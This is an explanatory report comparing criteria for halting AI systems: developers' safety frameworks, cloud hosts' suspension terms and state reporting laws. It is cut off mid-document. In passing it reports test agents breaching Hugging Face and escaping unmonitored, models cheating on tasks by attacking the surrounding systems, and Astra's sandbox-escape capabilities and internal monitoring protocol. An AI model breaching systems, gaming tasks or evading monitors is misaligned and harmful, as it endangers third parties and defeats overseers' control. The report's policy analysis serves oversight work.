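# When to halt an AI system: differing criteria among developers, cloud hosts and regulators

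## What a halting criterion consists of

Halting an AI system means stopping, in whole or in part, its training, its use inside the company that built it, its release or its service to the public. Developers, hosts and regulators can each do this. A developer trains the model and controls all of these activities until it gives out copies. A host is a company whose cloud, platform or app store runs or distributes the model. It can suspend a customer's account, shut down the machines that run the model, or take down the copy it offers. A regulator, meaning any public authority with powers over AI, can rarely stop a system directly, so it orders a developer or a host to act.

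Some ways of halting an AI system also stop unrelated work, and broader shutdowns stop more of it. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) sort the possible interventions by level, from software and network connections down to chips and buildings. They note that the party with technical control at a given level may not be the developer. A network operator might block one internet address or many, and a data center operator might disconnect one chip or the whole site.

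A halting criterion is the stated condition under which a party must, or may, halt a system. The halt itself can be quite narrow. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until the company had stronger security controls. OpenAI had concluded that Astra crossed a safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. That threshold was part of a halting criterion.

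### The six pieces

A halting criterion has six parts, all of which appear in an ordinary fire alarm rule. Suppose an office building's rule is that when smoke blocks 5 percent of the light beam inside a ceiling detector for ten seconds, the control panel sounds the alarm and everyone leaves at once. The quantity is the density of the smoke, the level is 5 percent, and the evidence is ten seconds of readings from one detector. The control panel is the judge, evacuation is the action, and the deadline is immediate.

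Changing any part of a fire alarm system affects what happens to the people in the building. If the panel waits for two detectors to go off, burnt toast causes fewer evacuations, but the warning of a real fire comes later. If a floor warden has to decide whether the fire is "serious", the threshold depends on the warden's opinion. If the action is a phone call to the fire brigade, people stay at their desks while someone makes the call.

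AI criteria differ widely in the quantity. Some concern capability, meaning what tests show a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet done harm with it. Others concern expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate this for each route of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the difference between that product with the model and without it. In an invented example, a thousand attempts a year, a 1 percent success rate and $1 million of damage per success come to $10 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $30 million, and the model's contribution is $20 million.

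Other criteria depend on harm already done, such as deaths or lost property. A host's criterion may depend only on breach of contract. The host can then cut off a customer whose model endangers nobody, and may have no grounds to halt a dangerous model if its customer has kept to the terms.

The evidence used and who judges it matter as much as the threshold itself. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A test can also underestimate a model's capabilities if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that seven of twelve developers' policies stated an intention to guard against this.

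### Capability thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

Developers' criteria usually have a middle step that the fire alarm lacks. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as a filter on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

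The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example in which the threshold is a model's ability to give advice that would help someone produce and release a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can, which probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

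A model can cross a capability threshold without being halted if its safeguards are good enough. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work, and there is less evidence about that than about what the model can do.

Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of a release decision as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for downloadable weights, since users can strip out the safety layers. If restricted access had a multiplier of 0.2, the $20 million in the example above would fall to a residual $4 million. But the paper's multipliers are illustrative guesses, and its evidence is weakest on this point. An outsider would have trouble checking a developer's report that residual risk is low.

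### The Seoul commitments

Today's developer criteria took their common form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, each made a voluntary commitment there to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tracks and what it does when they grow. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September.

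Each framework was to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Signatories promised to have processes for ensuring that they continued to develop and deploy a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no measures could keep the risk below the thresholds.

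Of the six pieces, the commitments fix the action and leave most of the others to each company. A signatory may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. It chooses the threshold level, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses its own residual risk. It should, however, give specific examples of intolerable situations and set thresholds whose breach can be assessed. The commitments set a deadline for publishing the frameworks, the next summit in France, but no time limit for carrying out a halt.

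By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither.

In Seoul, the governments of 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that companies' thresholds still differed substantially, even in which risks they addressed.

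### Vagueness and mismatch

People may disagree about when to halt an AI system because a criterion is vague or because they use mismatched criteria. A vague criterion has borderline cases, in which informed readers can disagree about whether an event meets it. Mismatched criteria measure different things or are set at different levels, so an event can meet one but not the other.

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about what the company's own framework required. The group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said that it was in compliance and, according to Fortune (2026), that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework.

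Two companies can honestly apply their criteria to the same model and reach different answers, even when nobody disputes the wording. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk concerns what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns whether a model's help with attacks results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same capability can meet OpenAI's threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that never leaves a locked laboratory may have the full capability but add almost nothing to expected harm.

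Parties can remedy vagueness by defining the disputed term, naming the test or appointing a judge, but these steps don't resolve a mismatch. A smoke detector and a heat detector can each have an exact setting, and a smoldering sofa will still set off only the smoke detector. Parties with mismatched criteria have to measure the same thing or agree on a way to convert one measure into the other. Anterola and colleagues think a conversion is feasible for these two cyber thresholds, because both describe roughly the same harm. They don't yet think one is feasible for OpenAI's higher "Critical" level, which has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

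Some vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but can measure the wrong thing. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Anyone with the training records can confirm that figure, but the size of a training run is at best a rough guide to danger.

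### Halting criteria and reporting criteria

A reporting criterion is the stated condition under which a party must tell an authority about an event. Meeting it does not by itself require a halt. Most current AI statutes aimed at the largest models contain criteria of this kind. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. The deadlines vary, with California ordinarily allowing 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

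The table breaks one criterion of each kind into its parts, using OpenAI's wording as METR reproduces it and the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Piece | OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold (halting) | California's critical safety incident (reporting) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the model can do | Mostly harm already done; one category covers a model that deceives its developer |
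| Level | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | For the harm categories, from one bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Evidence | Tests of the model's capabilities | The developer's discovery of an incident |
| Judge | OpenAI | The developer, which decides whether to file; a state office then reviews the report |
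| Action | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A report to the state |
| Deadline | Before deployment | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

A developer could complete the action in the right-hand column on time and keep the model running throughout. California's law does affect halting indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework, which gives any promise to halt in that framework some legal force. But the company writes the promise and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

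Reporting criteria can reasonably be set well below halting criteria, because a report is a small burden and a halt can be a large one. Arnold and Llerena argue for roughly this. They say a report is meant to produce the information officials need to judge the danger, so the law should not demand proof of danger first. Yet three of the four categories in the state definition require actual harm, so reports in those categories come too late to inform a decision to halt before the harm occurs.

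The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would lower the threshold for reporting, because three of its four triggers require no harm. The government's power to intervene would be narrower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but still act only on large events.

California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals suggest that officials do not think existing law gives them that authority. A statute built on them would need all six pieces, starting with what counts as an emergency. As Feldgoise and colleagues advise, officials would also have to work out where the incident originates, which intervention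 would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

Developers, cloud hosts and regulators currently each have their own means of halting an AI system and their own criterion for using it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official later told California legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" even for a report, according to Mission Local. If each party can find its own criterion unmet, they may all wait for one another to act. Shared criteria might get dangerous systems halted sooner, but they might also stop systems that should have kept running.

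## When developers' own safety frameworks call for a halt

A developer can stop a model earlier than anyone else, while it is still in training. The developer's safety framework states when it would do so. The large developers' frameworks differ in what they measure, how much danger they allow and whether they commit the developer to halting. OpenAI promises to halt in two situations. Anthropic made a similar promise until February 2026 and now mostly relies on its own judgment at the time.

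### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

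OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it can keep training the model under tighter security. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and its appendix of example safeguards covers only High. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

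OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and chooses in advance a score on each test that counts as a warning sign. It can follow these with slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to draw out more. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on the scores alone.

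OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The group aims for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favors pausing some of the work on a model over stopping all of it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

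The promise is weak because of the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on this version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to halt if its safeguards are inadequate, but it also decides what counts as inadequate. An outsider could predict when it would halt if the framework set a limit, such as no more than one attack in a thousand getting past the safeguards.

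Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its top two cyber tiers largely repeat the wording of High and Critical in the older framework. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the tiers have no counterpart to the older framework's instruction to halt development. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

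### Anthropic's move from promise to discretion

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. The industry recommendations are more demanding. At each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these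 recommendations on its own.

The thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold is unusually exact. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if capability normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

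OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is comparable to Anthropic's, but one of its two tests is a fivefold speedup over 2024 progress that lasts several months. Anthropic's threshold would probably come first, though the two baselines differ. The consequences differ more than the thresholds, because OpenAI stops developing the model, while Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and a published risk report that at least one outside party reviews.

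Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, in version 3.1 of its safety framework, that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the framework doesn't require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but such a review doesn't itself decide whether to halt.

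The change came partly because clear thresholds had become hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the old policy's threshold for automated research, but said that ruling that out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That's a fair point about how binding the old promise was, but a company has to withdraw a published promise in public. If it has full discretion instead, it can decide against a halt without anyone knowing that it considered one.

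### The other developers

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. For both weapons and cyberattacks, it judges added harm by comparison with a world without generative AI.

Meta's wording is closer to OpenAI's. Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical, Amazon has a single critical threshold in each area of risk, and xAI refers to numerical thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The table compares the seven frameworks, and METR is the main source for the last five.

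| Developer | Quantity | Level | Judge | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability | High and Critical | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | Promised: no deployment at High and no development at Critical until safeguards meet OpenAI's standard |
| Anthropic | Capability and, for misalignment, how heavily people rely on the system | A threshold for each listed risk, with none for cyber | Anthropic, with some outside review | Discretionary; some commitments depend on rivals |
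| Google DeepMind | Added expected harm, for weapons and cyber | "Severe scale" | The company | Conditions stated for deployment and development |
| Meta | How far a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario | Critical, if Meta can't mitigate the risk | The company | Promised for development; conditions also stated for deployment |
| Microsoft | Capability, in qualitative terms | Four levels, from low to critical | The company | Conditions stated for deployment and development |
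| Amazon | Capability | One critical threshold per risk | The company | Conditions stated for deployment only |
| xAI | Mostly benchmark scores | Numerical thresholds | The company | Conditions stated for deployment only |

Of the twelve published frameworks, METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. It counted firm and loose commitments alike. The counts date from December 2025, when METR was reading version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so they no longer describe the current frameworks.

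### How much risk is too much

A halting criterion would be easier to apply if the company had first said how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such statements in the same twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score.

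In their view, a good framework starts with a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. As a hypothetical example, a company might accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. The company then picks a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous enough to threaten that limit, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign appears. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company pauses.

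Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic, under its old policy, to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved judgment and that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The benchmark is also hard, since nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. Still, many of the gaps are avoidable, because a company that adopted the best practices among its peers would score 54 percent overall. Companies have less to copy from one another in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes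 risk tolerance, and there the same exercise yields only 39 percent.

### One model, three cyber tests

Cyber risk shows how much it matters whether a framework tests for capability or for added harm. The companies' tests can be tried on a real model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

*Path to Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's evidence for concluding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went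 from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

These results alone would not show whether Google DeepMind's criterion had been met. Someone would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed without it and how much damage each success would do. A criminal group without skilled programmers might gain much more from Astra than a government hacking team that already has a stock of unknown flaws. Analysts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the added harm was "severe".

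Anthropic has no cyber threshold for the same evidence to meet. As Anterola and colleagues recount, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and the required safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either, though Anthropic kept testing for cyber abilities. Anthropic mentions no new cyber threshold in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3. A model like Astra might still meet Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems if the company relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive assets. Otherwise, a halt would be at Anthropic's discretion.

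### Marginal risk and what rivals do

Comparisons with other companies' models can also make a halt more or less likely. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. In the earlier hypothetical example, one company's model added $20 million a year of expected harm to an existing $10 million. Suppose a rival then releases an equally capable model. If attackers gain nothing from having both, the second model's marginal risk is zero. Each company can then correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would not reduce the harm, which would remain at an expected $30 million a year.

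OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The capability threshold doesn't change, but a model that would have failed the old safeguard requirement could pass the lower one, so a halt becomes less likely.

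Meta's threshold may have the same effect, because a model reaches it by "uniquely" enabling a catastrophe. On a natural reading, that excludes a model that only matches what a rival already sells.

Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction, starting from the company's own plan and adding stricter commitments when it's confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. It says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind also says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations offer similar protection.

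The two clauses have different effects when companies don't know what their rivals are doing, which is probably the usual situation because outsiders have trouble checking a company's internal tests. If OpenAI can't confirm that a rival has been careless, its own requirements stay as strict as before, but if Anthropic can't be confident that its rivals are careful, its stricter commitments don't apply. OpenAI's wording is safer in this respect. Anthropic's is more candid about what a company under competitive pressure is likely to do, and it gives rivals a reason to show that they're being careful. Stelling and colleagues worry that any measure of risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

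### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about wording

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability under its safety framework. When the watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, the company replied that it had complied and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording.

The framework's entry for High cyber capability is ambiguous about which models require protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The column listing required safeguards implies that every High cyber model does. But in the neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI mentions models that could get around its internal controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A reader could conclude from this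 that only a highly autonomous model needs the protection.

Another passage at least partly supports the first reading. It calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. But OpenAI's claim of compliance is easier to defend under the second reading.

The capability threshold worked here to the extent that OpenAI classified the model as High and accepted that some safeguards had to follow, but there was disagreement about which ones. OpenAI then decided what its own rule meant in the report on the model that the rule was supposed to restrain. Any company that writes, interprets and applies its own criterion can do this, even in good faith. The new governance framework may also narrow future disputes of this kind, because OpenAI now names it as its framework under California law. A departure from the Preparedness Framework alone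 might therefore not raise the same legal question.

### Astra: a threshold and an incident at once

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 had two separate causes. The first was a breach of Hugging Face in July by agents that OpenAI was testing. The breach did not involve Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

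The second cause was OpenAI's finding that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra itself. The company reached this conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent.

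No capability threshold required the first set of pauses. The breach also exposed a weakness in relying on thresholds, which can't trigger precautions for a model whose developer has underestimated it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

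The written criterion more plausibly explains the August 7 pause. OpenAI gave the threshold as its reason and acted within a day, on evidence that the model might be Critical. This was a cautious reading of the evidence, but acting early was consistent with the framework, which asks for extra safeguards once OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical.

OpenAI's next steps are harder to match to its framework, which calls for a halt to "further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It declared Astra Critical on September 1, judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety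 overview* (2026).

OpenAI could argue that it complied throughout, because it announced new security controls together with the finding, and the clause requires a halt only until suitable controls have been specified. On that reading, a company with its list of controls ready never has to stop completely. The framework doesn't contain a Critical standard, so it can't be used to check whether the August controls met one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching this point, but had not yet done so on August 18, when it said it would revise it.

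The evidence on safeguards raises a similar problem. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But the framework sets no required score, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said beforehand whether 91.5 percent was enough to end the pause.

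Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI also expected its monitors to interrupt some harmless tasks, including tasks unrelated to security.

The result was a criterion much closer to the fire alarm rule than anything in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and sends a top-priority alert if the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff from the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule stops only that activity and doesn't address whether the company should be building the model. The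 monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, while smaller-scale research continued.

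Amodei's announcement fits the freedom to pause that Anthropic had set out in April better than it fits any of the policy's thresholds. A company can evidently halt without a criterion that requires it to, and can do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a rule based on harm would apply only afterward. Anthropic also accepted some of the disadvantage of acting alone, which its own policy had given as the reason for not promising to do so. But the same discretion would have allowed Anthropic to start training on schedule, and it lets the company decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

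## When cloud hosts' terms allow them to suspend a customer

Most developers rent at least some of the computers on which they train and run their models, so a cloud host can often stop a model that its developer has decided to keep running. The host's criterion for halting a model is in its contract, usually a customer agreement and an acceptable use policy that lists what the customer may not do. Hosts wrote these terms for ordinary websites and business software, and most of the terms concern hacking, spam, illegal content and unpaid bills.

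### The three largest clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives itself the widest discretion. Its customer agreement allows it to suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" (AWS, 2026). It may also suspend a customer whose use could harm other customers' systems, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. A material breach of contract, a missed payment or a bankruptcy is also grounds for suspension. AWS can suspend all or part of the service as soon as it has given notice.

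The liability ground is especially broad because almost any business could conceivably expose someone to a lawsuit. AWS could easily find a reason to suspend a customer if it wanted to, although a court could still ask whether its determination was reasonable.

Microsoft is more restrained in its terms for online services. Customers may not break the law, spread malware or try to get into other people's networks, among other things. If a customer breaks these rules, Microsoft may suspend the service, but "only to the extent reasonably necessary". It promises reasonable notice unless it believes it has to act immediately. It can also limit access to its AI services when it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer's use, or the model's output, breaks the rules.

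Under its cloud terms, Google (2025) must notify a customer who violates the acceptable use policy, and may suspend the customer if the violation isn't fixed within 24 hours. However, Google may also suspend a customer immediately for breaking any of a separate list of restrictions, which includes violating the acceptable use policy, so the customer may not get those 24 hours. An emergency clause also allows immediate suspension to protect Google's services, its infrastructure or its other customers. The clause doesn't cover harm to anyone else, so if a customer's software attacked a company that doesn't use Google Cloud, Google would probably have to rely on its bans on illegal activity and on violating other people's rights. When Google suspends a project, running workloads shut down and users lose access to the project, according to its *Project suspension guidelines*.

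Google's revision log lists no changes to the suspension section between October 2025 and June 2026. In September 2026, Google added a power to suspend customers who use certain slower forms of payment if it reasonably determines that they pose a risk of not paying, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares versions of contracts. Google has no equivalent clause for predicted risks from a customer's model.

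All three hosts have the right to suspend a customer but no duty to do so. The clearest duty in AWS's agreement falls on the customer, which must immediately cut off any of its users who put it in breach. A developer that sells access to a model running on AWS therefore has to cut off an abusive user, but AWS can choose whether to suspend the developer.

### No ground based on what a model can do

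Neither these suspension clauses nor the acceptable use policies behind them mention dangerous model capabilities or a developer's safety framework. Microsoft's and Google's terms both mention cryptocurrency mining. Google has extended its acceptable use policy to AI agents, but the policy forbids the same uses for them as for any other software.

AWS's acceptable use policy (2021), which lists only six prohibited uses, comes closest to taking a developer's safety framework into account. When AWS decides whether a customer has violated the policy, it may consider the customer's "policies and processes" for preventing prohibited activity, so a developer's safeguards might count in its favor. But AWS considers safeguards only once it suspects a violation, and it doesn't ask whether the developer has kept to its safety framework.

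A developer testing a new model on rented machines might find that it can break into well-protected systems. This finding might meet a capability threshold in the developer's own framework, but if the tests are lawful and stay inside the developer's systems, the developer has probably done nothing that the three hosts forbid. AWS could plausibly argue that the testing is a security risk to third parties under its clause because the model might escape, but the developer could just as plausibly answer that a contained test poses no such risk. By contrast, a crude program that sends junk email violates all three policies.

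The main problem is that developers mostly look at what a model can do or how much harm it could add, whereas hosts look at how a customer is behaving.

### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

The standard terms matter less for the largest developers, which can negotiate their own. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, has published a partly redacted contract with OpenAI in its financial filings, so readers can compare its terms with the standard ones.

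CoreWeave's standard terms give it at least as much freedom to suspend customers as AWS's do. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) allows CoreWeave to suspend or terminate service if it decides in its "good faith discretion" that a customer has violated the policy, even unintentionally. The policy also states that CoreWeave has no obligation to investigate or act.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, starts from the opposite position. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason" except on a short list of grounds:

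- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates
- an outage that both companies have agreed on
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster
- OpenAI's failure to pay undisputed bills
- a request from OpenAI itself

The list doesn't include danger to third parties or unlawful use. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or violates the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, which requires OpenAI to cover CoreWeave's losses when somebody else brings a claim. The contract's general cap on liability doesn't apply to this indemnity, so CoreWeave is well protected financially. But CoreWeave expressly has no right to terminate the contract over such use, and the indemnity can't stop an attack that is under way.

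When CoreWeave has grounds to suspend the service, it must notify OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids notice, keep the suspension as short as possible and use its best efforts to restore access. If the suspension results from a law enforcement order, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge it. After a termination, CoreWeave generally has to keep providing the service for a transition period, whose length is redacted.

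The two kinds of contract treat government requests differently. AWS may end a customer's service immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official's letter might be enough. The same letter to CoreWeave about OpenAI would have to be legally binding and come from a body with authority over CoreWeave, so a regulator with power only over developers might not qualify. CoreWeave could perhaps rely instead on its clause about events outside its control, which covers "government actions or restrictions", but only if it couldn't reasonably work around them.

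OpenAI's protections go further than those other large customers have obtained. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave temporarily limit service at its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect the security of its network or its suppliers' networks, or to obey a government demand. These grounds would let CoreWeave act if Meta's software threatened CoreWeave's own systems, but they don't include a threat to the rest of the world.

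CoreWeave therefore has wide discretion to suspend a small customer, which is unlikely to be training a frontier model, but almost none to suspend OpenAI, which has built a model that, by its own classification, is Critical.

### What a host can see

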